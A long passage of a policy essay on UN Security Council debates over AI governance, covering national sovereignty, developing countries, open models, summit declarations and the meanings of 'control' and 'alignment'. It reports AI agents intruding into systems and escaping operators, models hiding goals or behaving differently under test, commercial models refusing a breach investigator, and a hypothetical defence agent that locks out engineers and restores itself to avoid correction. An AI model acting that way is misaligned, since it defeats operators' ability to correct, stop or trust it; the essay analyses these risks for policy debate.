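Kratsios told the Council in 2026 that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express. There is some sense in this, because an inspector who cannot tell a rigorous safety test from a superficial one may approve both. The American government is also better placed than the UN to learn how frontier models work, because most of the companies that build them are under its jurisdiction.

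But most national governments do not understand frontier AI well either, and pooling scarce expertise is one of the better reasons to have an international body. Bengio complains that the companies themselves do not know how to make their systems reliably safe. If ignorance disqualifies a regulator, it should arguably also count against what Kratsios calls "permissionless innovation", in which companies proceed without first seeking approval.

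Kratsios wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices so that each state could build its own expertise. He said American representatives would legislate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their people. He wanted an open system built on "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

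National governments can respond faster than the UN. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams, while AI develops faster than diplomats can agree. If a laboratory loses track of an AI agent one evening, its government can order it to shut down its servers that night, while the Security Council would still be arranging a meeting.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He thought it unrealistic for any country to produce everything itself, and advised governments not to wait until they had tried and failed to do so. That may be good economic advice, but a country that follows it has roughly the authority of a customer. India can choose which American model its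 hospitals use, and test it if it has the staff, but it cannot decide how the developer trains the next model or how securely the developer contains that model before release.

Kratsios's remaining reason is that central control invites abuse. In 2025 he told the Council that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that people will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He did not explain how, but governments or companies might try to capture a world regulator that could license or forbid every powerful model. The regulator's mistakes would also apply everywhere, so nobody could move to a country with better rules.

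This is probably his best argument, and people who want international rules share the fear behind it. Bengio and Sam Altman both named concentrated power as a major danger. Altman told the Council in 2026 that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. However, power would also be concentrated if one country won the AI race outright, and Trump says he wants the United States to win.

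The argument is also directed at a stronger form of international authority than the UN has set up. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called it a misrepresentation to say the UN was getting into AI regulation. He said regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions" and the new UN mechanisms would be places to cooperate. The Security Council can go further, but only if the United States does not use its veto.

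Kratsios seems to have anticipated this reply when he warned in 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". His worry is reasonable, because if enough large markets adopted a voluntary testing standard, an American company might have to follow it whether or not Congress agreed. But such pressure on exporters would fall far short of tyranny.

### National authority and strict rules

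The American speeches tend to conflate who should make the rules with how strict the rules should be. The Indian Express notes that China has imposed rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, while Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific laws. Both countries are exercising national authority. A government could reject every UN proposal and still forbid its own companies to train a model they cannot show to be safe.

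Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) offers an explanation for the American combination. It argues that by treating technological primacy as a matter of national security, the administration can oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous. Truthdig is a hostile critic, but the explanation fits Trump's talk of a race. It also shows that the American case rests on more than sovereignty, because an argument from the race with China would count against a strict regulator in Washington as much as against one in New York or Geneva.

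The sovereignty argument is therefore only as strong as domestic oversight. Kratsios promised the Council that the people's representatives would legislate. At a House hearing eight months earlier, Democrats had criticised him over the administration's campaign to thwart AI regulation abroad and in the American states (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*), whose legislators are also the people's representatives.

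The usual defence, that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules, is fair within the United States, but it is close to the case for common rules between countries. Ed Miliband told the Council that Britain would use its leadership of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. The United States opposed this. Someone could want uniform rules within a country and different ones between countries, for example because the world, unlike a country, has no elected legislature. That objection to international standards is about democracy, and the claim that rules in general stifle innovation adds little to it.

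Six days after the Council met, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's most prominent example of domestic oversight. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

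An outside auditor could be useful, particularly one who checks how a company contains its agents before release and has the power to examine failures the company would rather not discuss. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed a critical auditor would break a promise to the president rather than a law, and other countries would have no say. The accord shows that national oversight can move quickly, since governments at the UN agreed on nothing comparable that month, but not yet that it can restrain a company that disagrees.

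### Russia's version

Russia doubted in 2023 that the Council was the place to discuss AI, and it gave its most detailed reasons in a statement in September 2025. Its representative said he found it hard to see how such a general topic fitted the Council's mandate to maintain peace. He also complained of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" among the fifteen members, and said those states might use the Council to protect their technological lead.

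The complaint about numbers has some basis. The United States, Britain, France, Denmark and Greece held a third of the Security Council's seats in 2025, well above the Western share of UN membership, and Slovenia, another EU member, held one more. But those states could not have adopted a resolution over Russia's veto. The complaint is stronger when applied to what Western governments do outside the Council. Russia objected that the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025 did not reflect the views of all the countries concerned. It asked who would decide which uses of AI were "responsible", and expected the same small group to do so.

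Russia, unlike the United States, is not hostile to international bodies as such. Its representative asked the Council not to take his doubts as applying to the whole UN, which he thought "can and should" coordinate work on AI. He welcomed the Scientific Panel and the General Assembly's dialogue on AI governance, and wanted cyberattacks involving AI discussed in the UN's permanent mechanism on information security, where all countries take part equally. Russia wants more countries involved in discussions that states control, whereas the United States wants to prevent any international forum from making rules.

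In 2026, Russia's deputy representative said that human control over AI should be left to each state and that international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. The condition that dialogue be between governments is in tension with a meeting at which three of the four invited speakers ran AI companies.

Letting each state set its own controls makes sense where values differ. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether an AI system may refuse someone a loan without a human decision. National authority makes less sense when an agent is copying itself between countries. Russia and Brazil could define human control differently, but a program running on servers in both would be just as hard to stop, because control depends partly on how the program works, and legal definitions don't change that.

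Consensus is a further difficulty because it lets a single state block any rule, as in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, although it also protects small states from rules they never accepted. A government that wanted no international limits on AI could support Russia's consensus procedure and then use it to block them.

### When a failure crosses a border

The OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website is a fair test of national authority. To prevent another, Australia can secure its own computers better, investigate the intrusion under its own criminal law and stop buying OpenAI's products. All of this falls within its sovereignty, and better security would also help against human hackers. But because the agent's developer is in the United States, Australia cannot by itself inspect the training environment, require stronger containment or order a dangerous training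 run to stop. It may not even know that another agent has escaped unless OpenAI or the American government tells it.

A defender of national authority can reply that this calls for better American oversight and a reliable way for the United States to warn Australia, and that neither requires a global regulator. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. If those two governments supervised their own companies properly and warned others promptly, they could reduce much of the danger without negotiating a treaty among 193 states. Every other country would need two channels, one to each government. Officials could also share details of a security flaw privately, whereas a Council meeting might alert criminals to it.

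Governments are already trying parts of this proposal. Before the Council met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and the US government announced a channel for doing so on 25 September. The proposal is also consistent with Kratsios's speeches, since he supported dialogue and objected only to its turning into governance.

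Much depends on whether the host government will report bad news. An American official who learned that a new model had escaped would have to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure, and perhaps reveal what the model could do. A government that believes it is in a race has reasons to wait. Smaller countries would have little to bargain with if the warning came late. Several Chinese and American companies also publish models for anyone to download, and people can then run them in countries that neither Washington nor Beijing supervises.

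A warning also arrives after something has gone wrong. To prevent the failure, the host government would have to make its companies more careful beforehand, partly for other countries' benefit. The principle of national authority allows a government to do that. The United States could make the case for national authority much more convincing by passing a law that required outside testing before risky training runs and prompt notice to any country an escaped agent had reached. Australia would then have less reason to seek protection from the Security Council.

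## The case for equal access and shared rules

Australia has little say in how OpenAI contains its agents, but it is a rich ally of the United States and has its own cybersecurity agencies. Most governments have neither advantage. Many of them, unlike the United States, want international rules for AI. They also object to a few countries and companies having so much power over the technology, and regard this imbalance as a danger to peace even if no one ever loses control of an AI system.

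### What developing countries told the Council

States asked for a share of AI's benefits well before they discussed loss of control. Glenn (2023) reported in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* that nearly every country at the Council's first meeting on AI wanted an international system for sharing those benefits.

Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Council in September 2025 that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, according to the United Nations press summary. The internet covers 38% of the continent, compared with a world average of more than 68%. Attaf said that Africa did not want to fall behind, but also refused to become a "lab rat" for other people's technology.

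Computing capacity matters even to a country that has no plans to build a frontier model. A hospital without its own servers has to use a model that runs on a company's servers, usually abroad. It could lose access if the company changed its terms or the company's government restricted exports.

Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of technological dependency and "digital colonialism", particularly in Africa. Colonies typically exported raw materials and bought back finished goods. Here the raw material is data, which he said outsiders too often control. He wanted the Council to support regular monitoring of new AI threats. According to the United Nations transcript, he also argued for involving poorer countries because local people and organisations can notice signs of destabilisation before a conflict escalates.

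Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, called the subject "quite visceral" for Africans, who had suffered after earlier inventions such as gunpowder. He asked for global rules to limit the harm that a few countries and private companies could do with so much power. Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Hilton Todd, shared Russia's concern that rich economies would gain most from AI and that the widening gap could cause social tension and new conflicts. Panama wanted an international framework that guaranteed equal access.

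Algeria, Guyana and Sierra Leone left the Council at the end of 2025, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo took up the argument at the French meeting. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Elsewhere at the UN that week, the prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, also worried about depending on other people's rules as well as their technology.

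António Guterres compared AI with climate change and called both part of a "story of power". The comparison fits the risk of losing control quite well, since the Congo has no frontier laboratory but would still be exposed to agents that escaped elsewhere. But developing countries also have a lot to gain from AI, so the comparison fits its benefits less well. The International Monetary Fund estimated in July 2026 that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade in the right circumstances, The Straits Times reported. For governments that expect such gains, slowing AI down as a precaution would also mean giving up some growth, so they may accept it less readily than Yoshua Bengio would like.

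### How safety rules could favour the companies that write them

Suppose that governments adopt the common safety tests that Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked for. The people with the expertise to write them mostly work for the companies that build frontier models or for government agencies in the same few countries. They will probably choose methods they already use, such as months of testing by specialists in a secure data centre. OpenAI can afford this, but a start-up in Nairobi has to rent OpenAI's model instead of building its own, so it learns little about how to make one. When the committee meets five years later to revise the tests, Kenya still has few experts to send.

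A government can cite safety in bad faith to restrict exports that would help its competitors. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, complained of this at the Security Council in December 2024. He opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, 2024), which he said denied developing countries the use of new technology on equal terms.

Amodei's position shows why some governments are suspicious. He told the Council that countries must put aside their differences to confront AI's dangers. But he was also among the Western industry leaders who urged Washington to limit sales of powerful AI chips to China, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The two requests are compatible if fewer frontier developers would be easier to supervise, but they are much harder to accept for a country that would be left without any frontier developers.

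This objection is about who writes the rules and who pays for them. It does not show that the tests are unnecessary, since an agent from a small company in Nairobi could do as much damage as an equally capable one from San Francisco. Governments could answer much of the objection by applying the most expensive requirements only to the most capable models, paying for public testing centres and giving developing countries seats on the committees. Most of the countries that complained at the Council do not build frontier models, so strict rules for those models would affect them mainly through prices and access.

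The speakers did more to assert than to show that unequal power is a security problem, but there are at least two plausible connections. A government whose banks and army depend on a foreign model can be blackmailed by whoever can switch that model off. An escaped agent could hide in poorly defended networks, so helping poorer countries build expertise would also make a loss of control easier to contain. Bengio accepts part of the case. In 2025 he asked the Council to make sure that nobody used AI to gain an unfair advantage over other nations, and that all countries shared its benefits.

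### From the "runaway horse" to "digital hegemony"

China is the most powerful supporter of this position and also one of the two leading AI powers, so it has interests on both sides of the divide it describes.

In July 2023, China told the Council it hoped AI would not become a "runaway horse". In October, President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

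A Chinese standards committee was more explicit in September 2024. Its AI Safety Governance Framework describes a future risk that AI systems could acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. These are much the same risks that Bengio raises. The committee classed this as an ethical risk, along with discrimination and a widening gap between those who have AI and those who do not. An official Chinese text had therefore grouped loss of control with inequality two years before the French meeting.

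At the Council, Chinese diplomats mostly spoke about the inequality. In December 2024, three months after the framework appeared, Fu told members that AI was "not a cake for a small group of people" (Zhang, 2024, *China’s envoy*) and that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs it. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*). He presented Xi's initiative as the way to reach one.

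Fu's speech to the French meeting in September 2026 went further on both subjects. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks inherent in AI and risks from its use. Emergency response is the most interesting of these, because a government needs it only if prevention may fail. It is also close to the incident reporting that Bengio and Amodei wanted. But Fu was discussing military AI when he said that people must always keep the final decision, and the only threats he specified when he discussed regulation were terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs. The next day in Washington, Xi said more generally that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

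In the other half of his speech, Fu attacked the United States without naming it. He accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly "in their quest for digital hegemony", dpa-AFX reported. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) has the same passage in Chinese, including his complaint that such powers turn technology into a political tool. Fu said each country had the right to choose its own AI products. He argued that if governments forced others to take sides, technical standards would split and systems would stop working together, endangering everyone's security.

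He has a point about incompatible standards. If American and Chinese companies recorded their agents' actions in different formats, investigators would find it harder to follow an agent that had moved between their systems. But countries can agree on a format for incident reports without buying each other's models, so this supports common standards more than it supports free trade in AI.

China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu told the Council that it was the first intergovernmental body for AI, and he invited more countries to join. The Congolese complaint about receiving other people's standards could apply to this organisation too. How much influence smaller members have will depend partly on whether they can outvote China.

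China has so far given modest help with expertise. A group of states that works on AI training and skills held three workshops in China in its first two years, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. Nearly 200 representatives of member states attended. The workshops could help some governments negotiate, but they will do little to raise Africa's 1% share of data capacity.

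Fu raised the subject again on 24 November 2026, at a Council debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. According to El Balad, he asked members to protect every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and not to stretch the idea of national security too far. His wording resembles a central bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

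A similar bargain over AI could give poorer countries access in return for accepting inspections and limits, but it would be harder to verify. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and power stations generally need much less enrichment than bombs. But the same AI model can help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen, so inspectors would have to know what people asked it to do.

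### Control of AI and political stability

Chinese security officials also use "control" differently from Bengio, who means the ability to direct or stop a system. In an article for the magazine *China Cyberspace* on 13 September 2026, ten days before the Council met, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for firmer control of AI and closer government supervision. According to Tiền Phong, he said China needed this to protect political stability at home, defend itself against cyberattacks and disinformation from "hostile forces", and compete militarily with countries such as the United States.

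Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new threats to cybersecurity. He feared that foreign intelligence services would use AI to spy on a large scale and attack essential infrastructure. He also warned that Chinese people who used foreign models could leak sensitive information. Somalia had a similar concern about who controls data.

In Chen's view, an AI system could do exactly what its developer intended and still endanger the state if it helped people spread messages the government considered hostile. Other countries therefore have reason to ask what China means when it proposes rules to keep AI "controllable". A shared rule that people must be able to shut an agent down would be useful almost anywhere, but a rule that governments must be able to control what AI tells their citizens would help a government suppress its critics.

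Strict political supervision might still help with safety in one respect, since a government that watches its AI companies closely is well placed to stop a dangerous training run. But officials who can find forbidden opinions in a chatbot's answers may not know how to tell whether an agent is hiding a goal.

Chen's warnings are also hard to reconcile with China's diplomacy. When Western industry leaders asked for tighter limits on chip sales, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that stories about threats and hostile competition only made it harder for countries to govern AI together. Each government describes the other's models as a danger while promoting its own abroad.

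### Open models and dangerous capability

Developing countries could reduce their dependence on foreign companies by using open models. The developer of an open model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. A closed model stays on the company's servers, where the company can monitor users and refuse requests. A health ministry that downloads an open model can keep its patients' data at home and use the model without fear of the developer cutting off access. The ministry still needs computers to run the model, and will probably rely on the developer for the next version.

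The main objection to openness is that it gives the same independence to people who want to do harm. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Most of the danger is misuse, but openness also makes a loss of control harder to reverse. If a widely used open model turned out to have a hidden, dangerous goal, no company could switch off all the copies, and some of the people running them might never hear a warning.

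Clément Delangue gave the Council the most concrete reply, citing the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said, according to Mint. He concluded that the world needed open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself".

Hugging Face's records of the attack contained working attack code, and commercial models refused to help analyze them because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from a criminal, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face turned to an open model, which it could also run on its own machines, so it did not have to send the stolen passwords and other sensitive material in the records to another company.

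According to Quartz, Delangue later said that the model was the American chipmaker Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model, which complicates the usual distinction between American and Chinese AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted the irony that an American company was attacked by a second American company's agents and found a third's model too restricted to be useful.

People drew different lessons from the episode. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He was asking for fewer restrictions on American models, whether open or closed. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, warned that safety rules that restrict defenders' tools put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models, TechRadar reported.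 He expected the gap to widen as open models without safeguards became more powerful. His warning supports equipping defenders, but it also supports the objection to open models, because attackers would use them too.

Delangue's experience is good evidence that crude safeguards can obstruct a victim at the worst moment, but weaker evidence that powerful models should be open. A company could vet its customers' security teams in advance and give them a less restricted version. But the company would then decide who counted as a legitimate defender, and a hospital in Kinshasa might wait a long time for approval. Victims using a model on the company's servers would also have to share stolen passwords with the company. Delangue has a commercial interest in whether powerful models are open, and so do others. TechRadar reported that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies have opposed possible American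 restrictions on Chinese open models, mainly because of the cost to smaller developers.

His argument is also much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A security team can use a model to find a flaw and may be able to repair it the same day. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, others could use the same model to work on a vaccine. But they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the virus spread, and the poorest countries would probably get it last.

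Governments could allow most models to be open and restrict only those that fail tests for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or an ability to evade shutdown. Developing countries would keep access to nearly all the useful technology. They would have less reason to distrust the restrictions if their own scientists helped design the tests and could see the results.

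## What states and researchers mean by control and alignment

If governments agreed to restrict models that can evade shutdown, they would still have to decide who should be able to shut a model down. It could be the developer, the hospital or army that uses the model, or the government of the country where it runs. International texts on AI often call for human control or oversight without saying whose. Speakers at the Security Council can therefore mean at least three different things by "control", and at least three more by "alignment".

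### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits outside the UN since 2023, and each produced at least one joint text. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 participating countries, including the United States and China, along with the European Union. The participants agreed that the most capable models could pose substantial risks through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also agreed that the harm could be catastrophic even if unintended, and that many AI risks were international by nature.

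This wording is cautious, and governments agreed that there was a control problem before they agreed on what control was. "Issues of control" could describe a system that copies itself to hidden servers, or one that merely ignores some of its instructions. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, one researcher warned that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined".

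The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces three texts from the second summit, in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity that does not mention loss of control. The next day, however, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight. It might do so by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The ministers also referred to preventing "misuse or misalignment", treating the two as separate problems.

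The Seoul ministers' statement describes loss of control more clearly than any of the other summit texts. Its description is also easier to apply than Bletchley's, because an evaluator can test whether a model copies itself without permission. The ministers wanted to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never before agreed to develop such thresholds together. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

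This momentum faded at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Days before the summit, Yoshua Bengio presented the first full International AI Safety Report, which Free Malaysia Today covered under the headline *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) praises the two earlier summits for their work on safety and promises more work on threats to reliable information, but it does not name loss of control or set any thresholds. It covers only civilian AI. Business Standard counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union among its signatories, while the United States and Britain refused to sign.

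Both returned for the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Bhavsar's *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (2026) lists wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and secure systems among the declaration's seven themes. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) also mentions respect for national sovereignty. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) quotes the declaration's main sentence on safety, which calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" to build trust and maximise benefits.

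The New Delhi wording does not exclude loss of control, because an agent that had escaped its operators would be neither secure nor robust. But a government could satisfy that wording by protecting a chatbot from hackers. At Bletchley, the reason for safety had been to avoid catastrophe, while in New Delhi it was mainly to encourage people to use AI.

The wording grew vaguer as the number of signatories rose from 27 countries in Seoul to at least 86 in New Delhi. This may be partly because a larger group finds it harder to agree on a specific danger. The hosts' choice of broader themes and the change of American government between Seoul and Paris may also have contributed.

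### Texts from the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. The Scientific Panel later quoted the Compact's commitment "to ensure human oversight of technology" in ways that advance sustainable development and human rights. A government could honour that commitment by letting people appeal to an official when an algorithm refuses them a benefit, without finding out whether anyone could stop an AI agent that had escaped human control.

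A 2025 report for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents, was far more direct. The expert group that wrote it, chaired by the futurist Jerome Glenn, warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become uncontrollable and that people might then be unable to restore reliable oversight. The group proposed a global observatory, a certification system, a UN convention on AGI and a study of a possible UN agency. These are among the strongest proposals in any document with a UN connection, but no government had to agree to them, and former Assembly presidents do not speak for their countries.

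The Scientific Panel stands somewhere in between. The Assembly created it through resolution 79/325, which also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. According to a United Nations transcript, they were appointed in February 2026 and wrote their first report in about a month and a half. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, called the report "the minimum we all agree on".

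The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim, that members broadly agree but need not endorse every point. It nevertheless finds that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more independence, and that current oversight does not reliably catch systems that pretend to share their developers' goals, pursue hidden ones or recognise when they are being tested. The Panel's September 2026 brief then defined loss of control.

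The Panel does not recommend policies. Ressa told journalists that this was up to governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so a government could attend and still reject the Panel's account of the problem. Before it met, according to UN News' *'The science is here'*, António Guterres concluded from the report that governments and the public would lose influence over the result if AI kept advancing without shared rules. He was talking about political influence over AI, whereas the Panel's warning about agents is about whether anyone can stop a particular system.

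### Three kinds of control

Governments usually use "control" to mean either command of force, in which a person decides whether to attack, or national control of a technology, in which a state can set the rules for the technology and no outsider can take it away. Safety researchers mostly mean operator control, in which the people running a system can correct it or switch it off.

Suppose a country builds an AI agent to defend its military network. The agent has no access to weapons, and officers approve every attack. A domestic company wrote the software, which runs in a state-owned data centre. The developers trained the agent by rewarding it for every hour in which no unauthorised person altered the network's files.

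The company's engineers find a fault and try to install a corrected version. The agent treats the update as an intrusion, cancels their passwords and restores its old version from copies it has kept at several bases. The officers still decide on attacks, and no foreign government or supplier has any power over the technology, but the engineers can't correct the agent or switch it off.

The officers' control may weaken too. As in nuclear command, the quality of their decisions depends on the information they receive, and that information passes through a network that the agent no longer lets anyone repair.

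National control also has several meanings. For Michael Kratsios it is mostly about supply. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) quotes him as saying in New Delhi that "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption is achievable". The Panel is also concerned with influence. The United Nations report warns that countries which rely on foreign models and data centres can use AI and still lose "practical control" over its standards, its safeguards and how well it suits local needs. It adds that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, so nearly every other government is in this position to some extent.

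Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested how small states could have some control over AI without owning it. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), she told a session in New Delhi that Singapore makes no aircraft but still has to care how others build, maintain and direct them, because its airport would not survive otherwise. She also warned that badly aimed rules could give citizens a false promise of protection.

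The comparison with aircraft suits national control well, since Singapore can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land. It suits an operator's control less well, because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might behave better when it is being inspected or try to resume operating after the authorities have shut it down.

Bengio told the same session that he thought operators' control was becoming harder because people see much less of what an agent does. Someone who uses a chatbot reads its answer and then decides what to do with it, while an agent may work for hours or days with its own passwords and internet access. The Panel found that having a person check the work at the end, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It recommended involving people where a task is uncertain, depends heavily on context, calls for ethical judgement or cannot yet be checked automatically.

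Giving operators more control over a model can also leave other countries with less. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can halt it if it misbehaves, but can also cut off a hospital in Mogadishu that uses it. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released. According to a table in the United Nations report, the same trade-off applies to misuse. Outsiders have no control over proprietary models and medium control over models with published weights, but developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of the published ones.

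Who should hold the off switch is therefore a political question, even when everyone agrees that one should exist. Bengio would probably answer that several parties should be able to check that it works. According to Digital Watch's machine-generated summary, when he was asked in New Delhi about sovereign AI, he said that sovereignty should mean partnerships and agreements that countries can verify, rather than walls.

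### Whose values a system should follow

"Alignment" can cause similar confusion. At Bletchley, governments wrote of alignment with "human intent", which is close to how engineers use the word. In this sense, a system is aligned if it does what its developer or user meant it to do, even if the intention is bad. For example, a program that reliably finds and deletes criticism of a president is aligned with the intent of the official who ordered it.

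Other texts base their aims for AI on rights. The leaders in Seoul wanted AI to promote "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", and the Global Digital Compact links human oversight to human rights. On this view, a system should not help an official silence critics, whatever the official intends.

A third view is that AI should reflect the values of the country that uses it. Governments can use this view as a pretext for censorship, but they can also have good reasons for holding it. The Panel finds that existing systems mainly reflect English-speaking and Western assumptions, which can marginalise most of the world's people. A health ministry in Senegal, for example, might reasonably want a medical assistant that takes into account how families there make decisions, instead of one that treats every patient as an American would expect to be treated.

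Suppose a government provides its citizens with a chatbot and instructs it not to discuss a banned demonstration. A nurse asks whether the police injured anyone there, and the chatbot refuses to answer. It has followed its instructions but failed to respect the nurse's right to seek information. Officials may say that it has respected the national preference for public order, but the nurse is also part of the nation and may not share the values they attribute to it.

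Whether the chatbot is aligned therefore depends on the speaker's standard, and better engineering cannot settle which standard to use. Engineering matters more if the chatbot has learned to give approved answers during inspections and different ones afterwards, because then the government cannot rely on it to follow instructions and a human rights lawyer cannot rely on it to respect rights. Anyone who wants a system to follow particular values needs a reliable way to give it those values and check that they have lasted.

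This gives rival governments a common interest in technical alignment research, but also a reason to be wary of each other's success, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully helps a censor as much as a doctor. A country could contribute honestly to the research and still use the results in ways its partners consider abhorrent.

Values can also enter a model without anyone choosing them. The United Nations report cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, possibly because state media had shaped the models' training text. If the developers did not intend this, the models were misaligned with their developers but produced answers that some governments would want.

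The Panel uses "alignment" broadly. It lists bias, deception by AI systems, sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, right or wrong) and loss of control as alignment risks, and elsewhere writes of governments aligning companies' choices with the public interest. These problems may share technical causes, but they need different remedies. A regulator can penalise a company for a biased hiring program, and new owners or new laws might bring its business choices closer to the public interest, but engineers would still need a way to detect a hidden goal in an AI system.

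### Why governments can agree on the words

Nearly every government that has spoken on the subject could agree that AI must remain under human control, but they could mean different things by it. Russia could let each state decide what control requires. A government worried about autonomous weapons could take it to mean that an officer approves each attack, and China could take it to mean its supervision of companies and content. The United States could say that its own laws and laboratories already keep AI under control. Bengio could also agree that AI must remain under human control, but he would expect developers to prove, before training a system, that they can stop it.

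No government would have to change its policy, so the agreement would do little for safety. It might still be a useful first step, because officials who have accepted the principle may find it harder to oppose a meeting about the details. Something similar happened after Bletchley, where governments accepted the vague phrase "issues of control". Six months later, most of them agreed in Seoul on a list of behaviours to worry about. But the later texts from Paris and New Delhi were vaguer again.

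Governments can clarify a promise to keep AI under control by specifying what would break it. For command, investigators would look for an attack that no authorised person had approved. For national control, they might ask whether a foreign supplier could cut off a hospital or change its software without consent. An operator's control would fail if engineers ordered a system to stop and some copies kept running. Governments that accept all three tests know what they have agreed to, even if they care about one much more than the others.

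The Panel says that human oversight of agents is not yet a measurable requirement with clear expectations about intervention, reversibility and accountability. Rules could make these expectations fairly concrete. For example, a developer might have to show an outside inspector that it can halt every copy of an agent within ten minutes, undo the agent's recent actions where possible, and name the person responsible. The ten-minute limit is arbitrary, and some actions, such as publishing a stolen password, cannot be undone. But governments that disagreed about the limit would at least be discussing the same kind of control.

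### State framings and research models compared

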